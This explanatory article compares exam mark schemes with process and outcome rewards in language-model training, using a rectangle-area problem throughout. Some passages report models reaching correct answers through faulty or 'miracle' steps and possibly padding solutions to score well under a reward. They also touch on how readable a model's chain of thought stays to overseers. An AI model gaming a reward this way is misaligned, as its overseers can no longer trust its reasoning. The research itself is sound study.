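# Rewarding the expected reasoning path: reference-based grading in classrooms and in the training of AI models

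## Background: grading the steps of a solution

Reference-based grading scores a worked solution by comparing its steps with those of a stored *reference solution*. Teachers and examiners have long used model answers to mark mathematics. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained AI models in a similar way. The model writes out a solution, and a program or a second model rewards the steps that agree with the reference. Both practices work less well when a problem has more than one good solution.

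Suppose students have to find which rectangle with a perimeter of 20 has the largest area, and what that area is. Let *l* be the length, *w* the width and *A* the area. Half the perimeter is 10, so *l* + *w* = 10. Two solutions follow, reduced to their results.

| Reference solution | Alternative, with sides 5 + *t* and 5 − *t* |
|---|---|
| *w* = 10 − *l* | *A* = 25 − *t*² |
| *A* = 10*l* − *l*² | *t*² is at least 0 |
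| *A*′ = 10 − 2*l* | *A* is at most 25 |
| *l* = 5 | *A* = 25 |
| *A* = 25 | |

The reference solution uses calculus. It writes the area as a formula in *l* alone and takes the derivative *A*′, the rate at which the area changes as *l* grows. That rate is zero at the maximum, which gives *l* = 5, *w* = 5 and an area of 25. The alternative solves the problem without calculus. Since the two sides add up to 10, it writes them as 5 + *t* and 5 − *t*, so the area is (5 + *t*)(5 − *t*) = 25 − *t*². A square is never negative, so the area is at most 25, and it reaches 25 when *t* is 0. The alternative is, if anything, the tidier proof, because the reference solution as written doesn't check that *l* = 5 gives a maximum rather than a minimum. Both solutions are correct, but they share only the final result. A *valid alternative* is a solution, like the one with *t*, that is correct at every step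 but takes a different route from the reference.

### Marks for method and marks for answers

Exam boards grade the steps of a solution with a *mark scheme*, a document that tells examiners which steps and answers earn which marks. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2024) for a GCSE mathematics paper, an exam that English pupils usually sit at 16, sorts marks by letter. M marks go to a correct method that could lead to a correct answer. A marks, for accuracy, go to results that follow from a correct method. B marks do not depend on method, and "follow through" marks reward correct working after an earlier slip. Pearson Edexcel's *General Instructions for Marking*, written for the A-level that comes two years later, allow an accuracy mark only if the relevant method mark has been earned. A correct answer can therefore earn less than full marks, as the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) warns its markers.

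Suppose a scheme for the rectangle offers three marks: an M for writing the area as a formula in one unknown, an M for differentiating and setting the result to zero, and an A for 25. The reference solution earns all three. The alternative earns the first with 25 − *t*², but it contains no derivative, so a marker who follows the scheme literally withholds the second mark and, under Edexcel's rule, the accuracy mark too. The alternative therefore gets one mark out of three, even though it is a complete proof. If the scheme had asked for "a valid method for finding the maximum" instead of "differentiating", the same script would have earned full marks.

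AQA tells examiners to credit any valid method, whether or not the mark scheme covers it, and to ask a senior examiner when in doubt. In an AQA training video, Andrew Taylor, who heads the board's maths curriculum team, gives the example of a student who multiplies by repeated addition. The method is clumsy and will probably go wrong, but it could lead to a valid solution, so it earns method credit. For questions that can be solved in many ways, Taylor says the board can either list each likely solution with its own marks, or state in general terms what each mark is for, add one typical solution and trust the examiner's judgement. He often finds the general version better, because examiners get confused when they have to keep track of three or four listed methods.

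Exam boards do not foresee every creditworthy answer, so after the exam senior examiners spend days reading real scripts and adding the missing answers to the mark scheme. Taylor concedes that some unfairness remains, because marking 200,000 scripts consistently sometimes means giving no marks to work that seems to deserve some but does not fit the scheme.

### Training a model on its own solutions

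A language model writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it has computed, so it may solve the rectangle problem with calculus on one attempt and with *t* on another. The text it writes while working towards an answer is its *chain of thought*. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) cautions that such text does not guarantee reasoning, since a model can write at length and still be wrong.

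Reinforcement learning uses the randomness in a model's output. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make solutions with higher rewards more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good solution, as long as it produces one by chance often enough for the grader to identify it.

The simplest grader checks only the final answer, and the score it gives is called an *outcome reward*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained largely in this way. The developers sampled 16 solutions to each question and checked the final answers by rule. A mathematical answer had to appear in a set format, and a program had to pass test cases. They also rewarded solutions that followed a prescribed layout, but did not otherwise grade the reasoning.

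Both solutions to the rectangle problem earn full outcome reward. So does a solution that reads "20 divided by 4 is 5, and 5 times 5 is 25", without explaining why the best rectangle should be a square. *Process supervision*, which is any training signal for intermediate steps, is meant to distinguish between such solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes it as rewarding each correct step instead of only the correct final answer. People cannot read every solution that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, a *process reward model*, to score the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check of the result exists and process feedback elsewhere.

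### Four ways to score a step

Researchers have used at least four different tests to decide which steps to reward as correct, and a valid alternative to the expected reasoning is graded differently under each.

One test, called *reference matching*, is whether a step agrees with a reference solution. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares intermediate results by fixed rules. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the similarity between the model's step and an expert's. In *ExpRL* (2026), a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how far a step advances the reference path. A rule that compares results gives no credit for 25 − *t*² or the two lines after it, because none of them appear in the reference solution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures agreement, not correctness in general, and that a valid derivation with other intermediate results may get incomplete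 credit. They also keep one reference per problem fixed throughout, so their method has no equivalent of the days that senior examiners spend extending a mark scheme.

A grader can also judge whether each step is correct, whatever the route, without a reference solution. This is *validity judging*. The human labelers in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) worked this way. The researchers gave them the final answer but withheld reference solutions, so as not to bias them towards one path. Every line of the solution with *t* passes this test. However, the grader has to follow unfamiliar mathematics unaided.

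Judging each step's validity with access to a reference solution is meant to ease that burden. *Step-KTO* (2025) includes the correct solution in the judge model's prompt, but tells the judge to mark a step negative only if it is clearly wrong and stops the solution from progressing. Under these instructions, a valid alternative keeps full credit. However, a judge that sees one worked solution may start comparing steps to it, which would turn the method into reference matching. We can't tell from the prompt alone whether this happens.

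Estimated progress works differently again, because nobody inspects the step. A model takes the solution as it stands after the step, finishes it many times over, and the grader counts how many of the finished versions reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out two common ways of turning the count into a label: the share of continuations that succeed, or a plain yes if at least one does. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward should be the change:

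> progress = chance of a right answer after the step − chance of a right answer before it

If 2 of 8 continuations succeed when started just before the model writes the sides as 5 + *t* and 5 − *t*, and 6 of 8 succeed when started just after, that step earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Calculating this requires the right final answer but no reference solution.

A step's score depends on which model finishes the solution. A model that knows little beyond the standard calculus method may often fail to continue correctly from 25 − *t*², and the step then scores badly even though it is correct. A very capable model can recover from almost any mistake. Setlur and colleagues point out that it succeeds equally often before and after a useless step, such as restating the question, so its success rates barely distinguish one step from another. They recommend a helper model that differs from the one in training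 and is neither too weak nor too strong.

Progress therefore doesn't always match correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes checking whether the current step is correct from predicting whether the solution will succeed, and warns that training data built on such predictions may hurt a model meant to check steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that estimates from sampled continuations can diverge from a step's correctness. For Setlur and colleagues, the gap is partly deliberate, because they do not want to penalize a model in training for trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps that it may need to discover an answer.

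Only agreement with a reference solution counts as reference matching, but the literature often groups all four tests under the same heading. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers human judgements of correctness, labels estimated by searching through continuations, and labels generated with the guidance of a reference. That grouping is sensible in a survey of techniques, but it makes it easy to apply a result about one technique to another. The people who labelled steps for OpenAI had no expected route in front of them, though a reader may picture one when OpenAI writes that process supervision encourages a model to follow a "human-approved process". Evidence that their labels help is therefore evidence for validity judging, and extending it to reference matching requires a further argument. Likewise, the complaint that step rewards punish originality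 applies much less to a grader that accepts any correct step.

Some researchers do keep the tests separate. *Policy-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Spatial Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that counts how many reference steps have an equivalent in the model's reasoning, "same idea, not necessarily same words". One baseline is a process reward model that receives the question and the reasoning but no reference solution. Another grades answers with the help of up to 800 characters of the reference solution. The debate needs comparisons like these because they vary both the grader's task and its access to the reference.

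### From rewards to training

A reward has no effect until the training procedure turns it into a change in the model. The method that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe as widely used. It compares each solution with the others that the model has just written for the same problem. The result is the *group-relative advantage*:

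> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the mean, which gives it a positive advantage, and less likely if its reward is below the mean, which gives it a negative one.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If only two are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, their rewards are identical, so there is no difference to learn from. Li and colleagues, who also sample eight solutions, leave groups with identical rewards out of the update. Bista explains that GRPO compares rewards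 within one problem because problems differ in difficulty. A score of 0.6 might be very good on a difficult proof and disappointing on a simple sum, and the group mean corrects for that.

The formula has no term for whether a solution is correct. If eight solutions to the rectangle problem are all correct, but a grader gives equal rewards to the seven that use calculus and a lower reward to the one that uses *t*, the *t* solution gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The size of the shortfall doesn't affect these figures, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. So partial credit, which in an exam still adds to a pupil's total, can here make a correct solution less likely. With an outcome reward, all eight solutions would have had equal rewards and zero advantage, and the update would have left the *t* solution alone.

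*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and mentions a 2025 proposal to drop it. Without the division, a small shortfall in the rectangle group would produce only a small push, but hard questions with a few lucky successes, which may be the ones worth learning from, would get less weight.

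Another limit of outcome rewards is that every step of a solution gets the same advantage, whether the step is good or bad (*VeriGate*, 2026). *DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step rewards, which standardises them across the whole group in the same way and then credits each piece of text with the sum of the standardised rewards from that point on. The credit for an early step therefore also depends on the steps after it. Other methods, including that of Li and colleagues, average the step scores into one number per solution and apply the formula above.

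### Three positions and four questions

Those who favour rewarding the expected steps want feedback on a solution's intermediate steps that steers the AI model towards reasoning people can follow and endorse. Critics who draw on education research reply that grading students against a model answer teaches them to reproduce it, and they expect the same of AI models. A third group would grade only the final answer. DeepSeek's developers, for instance, suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns limit what a model can discover.

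Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. Does rewarding a model for matching a reference narrow the range of solutions it produces? Does the model learn to imitate the reference or to understand the problem? How does this training affect *monitorability*, meaning how well someone reading the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing? And can graders, human or automatic, recognise a valid alternative and give it full credit?

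## How rewards for matching a reference solution work

Reference matching covers several quite different procedures. A valid solution that differs from the reference can lose most of its reward under one procedure and none under another, depending on what the grader compares with the reference and how training uses the score.

### Continuing the expert's solution

An outcome reward teaches a model nothing about a problem it never solves, because every solution in the group gets the same score of zero. Researchers at Google Cloud and UCLA designed *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* for such problems. It rewards the model for matching an expert's steps but does not constrain the thinking before each step. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce a demonstration piece by piece. The researchers argue that when the demonstrations are long and hard, small models overfit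 to them and reason no better on new problems.

The expert is another model, DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions to 1,000 difficult maths questions come in numbered steps with titles. The researchers turn a solution of *N* steps into *N* − 1 exercises. Exercise *k* contains the problem and the expert's first *k* − 1 steps, and the model has to write step *k*. It begins with a private monologue of any length and then commits to the step itself. A program compares that step with the expert's:

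> reward = 2*M* / *T*

*T* is the combined length of the two steps, and *M* is the length of the text they share. To compute *M*, the program finds the longest passage that occurs in both steps, then searches on either side of it for more matches. Identical steps earn 1, and steps with nothing in common earn 0. A response in the wrong format earns −1. The model makes eight attempts at each exercise, and GRPO turns their rewards into advantages as usual.

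In the rectangle problem, for example, the expert's first step is *w* = 10 − *l*. If the program compares characters and ignores spaces, four possible first steps score as follows.

| Step the model writes | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 10 − *l* | yes | 1.00 |
| *w* = 20 − *l* | no | 0.83 |
| *l* = 10 − *w* | yes | 0.67 |
| *l* = 5 + *t*, *w* = 5 − *t* | yes | 0.35 |

The wrong step scores higher than two correct ones because it differs from the expert's by a single character. Real steps are longer and contain words, so the figures would differ, but the weakness remains. *RMSWeb* (2026), which deals with models that operate websites, describes the same problem. A text comparison rates "100" and "1000" as similar, and does the same for clicks on elements 18 and 19, which may be different buttons. Exact matching has the opposite fault of treating a difference in formatting like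 a completely wrong entry. To avoid both faults, *RMSWeb* first checks that two actions are of the same type, then compares the fields that matter, and uses text similarity only within a field.

The last row of the table is the opening of the solution with *t*. The model can write that opening but can't continue it, because the exercise ends after one step and the next one resumes from the expert's *w* = 10 − *l*. Since the model never reaches a final answer by its own route, a correct answer can't make up for the low score. From the second exercise on, the prompt already contains the expert's choice of method. The researchers also found that results improved when they gave the model the title of the next step. For the rectangle, a title such as "Differentiate the area" would leave the model little choice about what to do.

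The model can think about *t* at any length in its unscored monologue, but to earn a high reward it must then write what the expert wrote.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on this material in several ways. The averages below cover seven scores from four maths tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
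| Fine-tuning on the expert's final solutions | 16.3 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Outcome reward, starting from partial expert solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the expert's whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to the expert's steps | 27.6 |
| Similarity to the expert's steps, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

Outcome reward alone did not improve the average here, while step matching added three points. Fine-tuning hurt performance. A model fine-tuned by the dataset's creators scored only 11.7, and outcome training after fine-tuning brought the average back up to no more than 17.4. With a smaller model of three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average rose from 16.4 to 17.7 with outcome reward and to 19.5 with step matching followed by outcome reward.

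It is less clear how much of the gain comes from matching. The run that scored 26.6 used an older method called R³, which also lets the model continue from the expert's partial solutions, first from near the end and then from earlier points, but rewards only the final answer. Practice on partial solutions may therefore account for much of the improvement. The gap between the two methods may be even smaller than reported, because the seven scores printed for step matching average 26.9, not 27.6. The averages in the other rows are correct, which suggests a misprint in one score or in the average. On AIME 2024, a hard American competition, the model trained on steps solved 13.2% of problems against 10.0% for R³, over 32 attempts at each problem. The two were about level on the 2025 competition.

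The gain also depended on a filter that dropped exercises on which the eight rewards hardly differed. Without it, the average was 24.7, almost exactly that of the untrained model. The researchers applied an equivalent filter to the outcome-reward run, so the comparison between the two runs is fair in this respect.

The researchers then applied the method to software repair, where a step is a command that the model sends to the computer. They made 134,000 exercises from 5,000 demonstrations by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When given the right files, the trained model fixed 14.8% of a set of real software faults, compared with 5.8% before training and 8.4% for a fine-tuned model built on the same base. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, compared with 3.2% before training and 4.2% for the fine-tuned model. The researchers did not train a model with outcome rewards for comparison,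 partly because testing each repair is slow.

In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to models that write and run short programs while solving maths problems. They supply the expert's history, leave the thinking unscored and reward the similarity between the model's code and the expert's. Added to fine-tuning, this stage raised the score on the MATH500 test from 70.4 to 84.7 but lowered it on AMC 2023 from 68.1 to 64.0. Because the formula compares the text of the code, a different program with the same output loses marks. This is stricter than He and colleagues' statement that the model may explore different lines of thought "provided they converge to the correct executable outcome".

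### Comparing results instead of text

*StructReward*, the method of Li and colleagues, compares the result of each step with a reference solution and ignores the wording. The problems combine text with images. For each problem, the researchers take a reference solution from an existing dataset and keep only the steps that the dataset labels as correct. The model must number its steps and mark a result in each so that a program can find them.

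The program goes through the model's results in order and looks for a match in the reference. It accepts numbers that agree within a small tolerance and formulas that agree once it has put them into a standard form. Matches must follow the order of the reference, and no reference result can count twice, so a model gains nothing by repeating itself. The process score *P* is the share of the model's own steps that find a match. It enters the reward like this:

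> reward = 0.10*F* + 0.25*C* + 0.75 × *C* × *P* × (1 + 0.15*K*)

*F* is 1 if the solution has the required format, *C* is 1 if the final answer is right, and *K* is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the stated answer. Each is otherwise 0. Because *C* multiplies the process score, a solution with a wrong answer gets at most 0.10, however many of its steps match. Li and colleagues therefore use the step comparison only to rank solutions that reach the right answer. A valid alternative to the reference solution loses credit in this ranking. They concede that it gets "incomplete process credit", and the loss can be calculated from the formula.

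Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the rectangle problem. Five use calculus, and all their results match the reference. Two use *t* and have five steps each:

1. *l* = 5 + *t*, *w* = 5 − *t*
2. *A* = 25 − *t*²
3. *t*² ≥ 0
4. *A* ≤ 25
5. *A* = 25

Only the last result occurs in the reference, so *P* is 0.2. The eighth solution has the right format and a wrong answer. The rewards are then:

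> calculus: 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 × 1.15 = 1.2125
>
> with *t*: 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.5225
>
> wrong answer: 0.10

The mean of the eight rewards is about 0.901 and their standard deviation about 0.420, which gives these advantages:

| Solution | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 5 | 1.2125 | +0.74 | +0.38 |
| With *t* | 2 | 0.5225 | −0.90 | +0.38 |
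| Wrong answer | 1 | 0.10 | −1.91 | −2.65 |

An outcome reward would make both kinds of correct solution more likely by the same amount. *StructReward* makes the solution with *t* less likely, although every line is correct. It also penalises the wrong answer less than an outcome reward would, because the two alternatives are now also at the bottom of the group.

The formula also doesn't lower the score for leaving out steps of the reference, because *P* is a share of the steps that the model wrote. Li and colleagues do not discuss this. For example, the unexplained solution "20 divided by 4 is 5, and 5 times 5 is 25" has the results 5 and 25, which both occur in the reference in that order. If the program compares them as numbers, *P* is 1 and the solution gets the full 1.2125, more than twice the score of the complete proof with *t*. The step score therefore ranks the two solutions in the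 wrong order. Dividing by the number of steps in the reference instead would lower the shortcut's score but wouldn't raise the proof's.

Li and colleagues report higher scores on all four of their main tests for each of three model sizes. The averages rose by 3.6 points for a model with two billion parameters, 4.1 for one with four billion and 4.4 for one with eight billion. But the models also received fine-tuning on 5,000 worked examples and extra training in judging solutions and finding planted errors. Removing the planted errors lowered scores by 1.4 points, and removing the judging exercises lowered them by 0.9. No run removed only the step comparison, so the results show that a training package containing reference matching can improve a model, but not what the matching itself contributed. There was also only one run per model.

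### What changes the result

The penalty of −0.90 depends heavily on the other solutions in the group. With the weights above, the solution with *t* gets a reward 0.69 lower than a calculus solution and 0.4225 higher than a wrong one. Its reward is therefore above the group mean only if wrong solutions outnumber calculus solutions by more than about 1.6 to 1.

| Calculus | With *t* | Wrong | Advantage of the solutions with *t* |
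|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 7 | 1 | +0.38 |

So even *StructReward* makes the alternative more likely on a problem that the model usually gets wrong. It starts to penalise the alternative as the model becomes reliable at the expected method, and this can happen even when the alternative is more common. In the third row, five of the eight solutions use *t*, and training still makes them less likely and the two that use calculus more likely. Over many updates, this could displace a method that the model had preferred, though only measurements on real models can establish how far that happens.

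*ExpRL* avoids much of this problem by matching against references only on problems that the untrained model had failed in all of 64 attempts, where correct solutions of any kind are scarce at first. It then switches to an outcome reward. A developer who kept rewarding matches on problems that the model had since mastered would be in the situation described in the first row.

The advantage also depends on the weights. Changing them to 0.75 for the answer and 0.25 for the steps raises the advantage of the *t* solutions in the original group from −0.90 to −0.13. If the two weights still add up to 1, the advantage becomes positive only when the weight on the steps falls below about 0.19. Lowering that weight can make the advantage positive only because the group contains a wrong answer. When all eight solutions are right, any positive weight on the steps puts the alternative below the mean,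 and the size of the weight hardly changes its advantage.

Comparing results instead of wording helps a solution that follows the expected route in different words. A pupil's chatty version of the calculus solution and a terse one get the same *P*, whereas 2*M*/*T* would score them differently. The comparison helps much less when the notation differs. Someone who eliminates *l* instead of *w* gets *A* = 10*w* − *w*², which doesn't match *A* = 10*l* − *l*² unless the program is set up to treat the two letters as interchangeable. Comparing results doesn't help a solution that uses a different method, because its intermediate results are different. A second stored reference that used *t* would restore full credit in this case, but someone would have to write it in advance.

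The reward also depends on how many steps the proof is written in. The same proof condensed into two steps, *A* = 25 − *t*² and *A* = 25, has a *P* of one half and earns 0.78 instead of 0.52, so a pupil graded this way would get a better mark for explaining less.

### Consulting the reference only when needed

Other researchers use the reference at a different point. In *P2S* (Probabilistic Process Supervision), Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on reading comprehension and medical exam questions with free-text answers. They have no expert solutions, so the model writes its own references during training. It is given the question and the correct answer, and produces several chains of reasoning. The program discards badly formatted chains and, from the rest, keeps the one after which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. It repeats this throughout training,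 so the references change as the model does.

The program then cuts each ordinary solution, written without sight of the answer, into pieces of equal size. It scores a piece by how much the solution up to that point raises the probability of the rest of the reference:

> step score = log *p*(rest of reference | solution so far) − log *p*(rest of reference | solution so far, masked)

Here *p* is the probability that the model itself assigns to the text, and "masked" means that the program hides the solution so far. Subtracting the masked value prevents a piece from earning credit just because the reference continues with a common phrase. If the solution so far makes the rest of the reference four times as likely, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The program tries every point where the rest of the reference could begin and keeps the highest score. For the last piece, it uses the log probability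 of the correct answer instead. Later pieces count for more in the average, so false starts lower it less.

This matching is looser than in *StructReward*. The step *A* = 25 − *t*² probably doesn't make the calculus lines of a reference more likely, but it may well make the closing line, *A* = 25, more likely, and it could earn credit for that. However, a model that usually uses calculus will probably write calculus references for itself.

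When Zhong and colleagues use these scores matters more for a valid alternative. They apply the step scores only if every solution in the group fails. If at least one is right, they ignore the reference and give an outcome reward. In the group of eight above, the two solutions with *t* would therefore get +0.38, just like the calculus solutions. An attempt with *t* could lose out to a failed attempt that happened to resemble the reference only if it was itself unfinished or mistaken and every other solution in the group also failed.

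The method did well on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the reading test DROP, its average accuracy according to three automatic judges was 70.7%, against 68.4% for fine-tuning followed by an outcome-type reward. On the medical questions it scored 24.3%, against 22.9% for the next best method. Variants of the method on DROP are more informative for the present question:

| Version | Accuracy on DROP |
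|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7% |
| Step scores added to the outcome reward in every group | 69.9% |
| No step scores | 68.4% |
| All steps weighted equally | 68.0% |
| Reference picked at random from the candidates | 66.2% |

Leaving the reference out of groups that already contained a right answer did not hurt results and may have helped slightly. Using a randomly chosen reference gave worse results than using no step scores at all, so the benefit in this experiment depended on the quality of the reference.

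In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) warn that simple matching can give a failed solution that reaches many points of the reference a higher reward than a successful one that takes another path. Suppose a calculus solution gets four results right and then wrongly gives the area as 20. With one mark per matched result, it earns four marks, while the correct solution with *t* earns one. *StructReward* prevents this by multiplying with *C*, but it still ranks correct solutions by their resemblance to the reference. In Fu and colleagues' scheme, a solution that reaches the right answer counts as having reached every point on the way, so the solution with *t* gets all five marks.

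They also prove that this removes the conflict in principle. Each segment of a solution earns the number of reference points it adds, so the total depends only on how many points the model has reached by the end. Only solutions that reach the answer get the maximum, and all of them do. The best possible behaviour under this reward is therefore the same as under an outcome reward, provided that some way of solving the problem always succeeds. The proof concerns the end point of training, and limited training may stop well short of it. The timing of the credit also still differs, because a calculus solution earns marks along the way, while the solution with *t* earns most of its marks only in the segment that contains the answer.

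Their results suggest that the scheme is most useful on long problems. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on artificial maths questions in which 8, 16 or 24 links separate the given information from the answer.

| Reward | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| A judge's view of whether each segment is logically consistent | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
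| Reference points, credited to the whole solution | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Reference points, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the short problems, rewarding reference points worked better than an outcome reward only when every part of a solution received the same credit. With 16 links, it worked far better whether credit was uniform or assigned by segment, but with 24 links, only credit by segment was far ahead of the outcome reward. Rewarding logical consistency, the closest method in these experiments to judging validity, did worse than an outcome reward at every length. But these problems suit matching unusually well, because the program that generates them also supplies an exact list of the intermediate quantities. When models were trained on ordinary maths problems, the advantage mostly disappeared. The model trained on reference points solved 53.5% of AIME 2025 on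 a single attempt, compared with 56.0% for the one trained with an outcome reward. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the figures were 37.9% and 35.4%.

Both schemes protect valid alternatives, but once a solution has the right answer, its total reward no longer depends on its reasoning. The proof with *t* and the unexplained "5 times 5 is 25" therefore get the same reward. A developer who wants to reward good reasoning among correct solutions has to compare their steps somehow, and if the only standard is one stored solution, the reward will again penalize solutions that take other routes.

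### Process and outcome rewards in a small model

Unlike the experiments discussed so far, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) varies only the balance between matching and outcome reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose stored solutions spell out each calculation. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match an expected intermediate calculation, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The paper calls matching steps "correct", but this is reference matching, because a correct calculation that the stored solution doesn't contain earns nothing.

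The researchers trained one model with the process reward, one with an outcome reward and three with mixtures, keeping all other settings the same. They measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions. For some models, they also examined the reasoning on 15 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Logically sound solutions | Steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
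| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

The process reward scored ten points higher on accuracy. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once, and they caution that the difference is indicative rather than statistically confirmed. The mixture with 10% process reward did worse than no process reward. They take this as a sign that the two signals conflict, but it could equally be due to variation between training runs.

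In the paper's measurements, the process-only model had the lowest share of logically sound solutions, and its solutions differed most from the reference length, by an average of 6.5 steps against 3.6 for the outcome-only model. The abstract, however, states that process-only training produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the reference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers used to classify errors, often found contradictions in the process-only model's long solutions. With 45 questions, 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions, so the gap isn't negligible, but the estimate isn't firm.

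Oddly, the model rewarded only for matching the reference matched it less often than the untrained model did. It may have padded its solutions with extra steps despite the penalty for length, which would lower the share of steps that match. If so, the reward raised accuracy without producing the kind of solution it was designed for. The mixture with 90% process reward looks better in both respects and is only slightly less accurate, which suggests that even a small reward for the final answer may keep the reasoning orderly.

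The experiment can't show how much credit a valid alternative method loses, because nearly nine in ten of the test questions have reference solutions of only two to five steps, which leaves little room for another method. It also didn't include a model trained by judging whether each step is valid, so the ten-point gain may come from rewarding the expected route or simply from giving feedback on every step.

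## The case for rewarding the expected steps

Under an outcome reward, "20 divided by 4 is 5, and 5 times 5 is 25" earns as much as a proof, so training does not favour the proof. Supporters of step rewards consider this a serious fault. They also argue that people can oversee a model more safely if they approve of its reasoning as well as its answers, and that schools have good reasons to teach and mark a standard method. However, much of their evidence comes from graders that accept any valid step, so it only partly supports reference matching.

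### Right answers from bad reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for unsound reasoning behind correct answers. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on an outcome reward. Four annotators then sorted the faults in solutions with correct answers into six types.

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
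| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
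| Harmless errors | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The short answer to the rectangle problem rests on an unproven assumption, because it takes for granted that the best rectangle is a square.

To investigate miracle steps, the researchers made the model answer without showing its working. Its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other faults. The model could apparently reach many of these answers without its written reasoning, and the researchers suspect that it had memorised some of them from its earlier training data. They concede that they have shown only a correlation. If they are right, an outcome reward reinforces recall as much as it reinforces derivation.

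Stronger models had the same problem. The researchers picked 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right through faulty reasoning. On these, 4 of 29 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by its o4-mini reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions.

Mang and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Gemini also scored solutions against the rubrics, and they trained a small model to reproduce its scores. They then trained the four-billion-parameter model again from the start, using the rubric score instead of the outcome reward.

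They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct, and counted a solution only if its reasoning was also sound. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained on outcomes scored 26.7% and the one trained on rubrics scored 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer, more detailed working.

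Gemini also graded the solutions for soundness, so the same model wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and evaluated the result. The researchers compared its grades with those of human experts and found close agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But they could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of having Gemini as a teacher.

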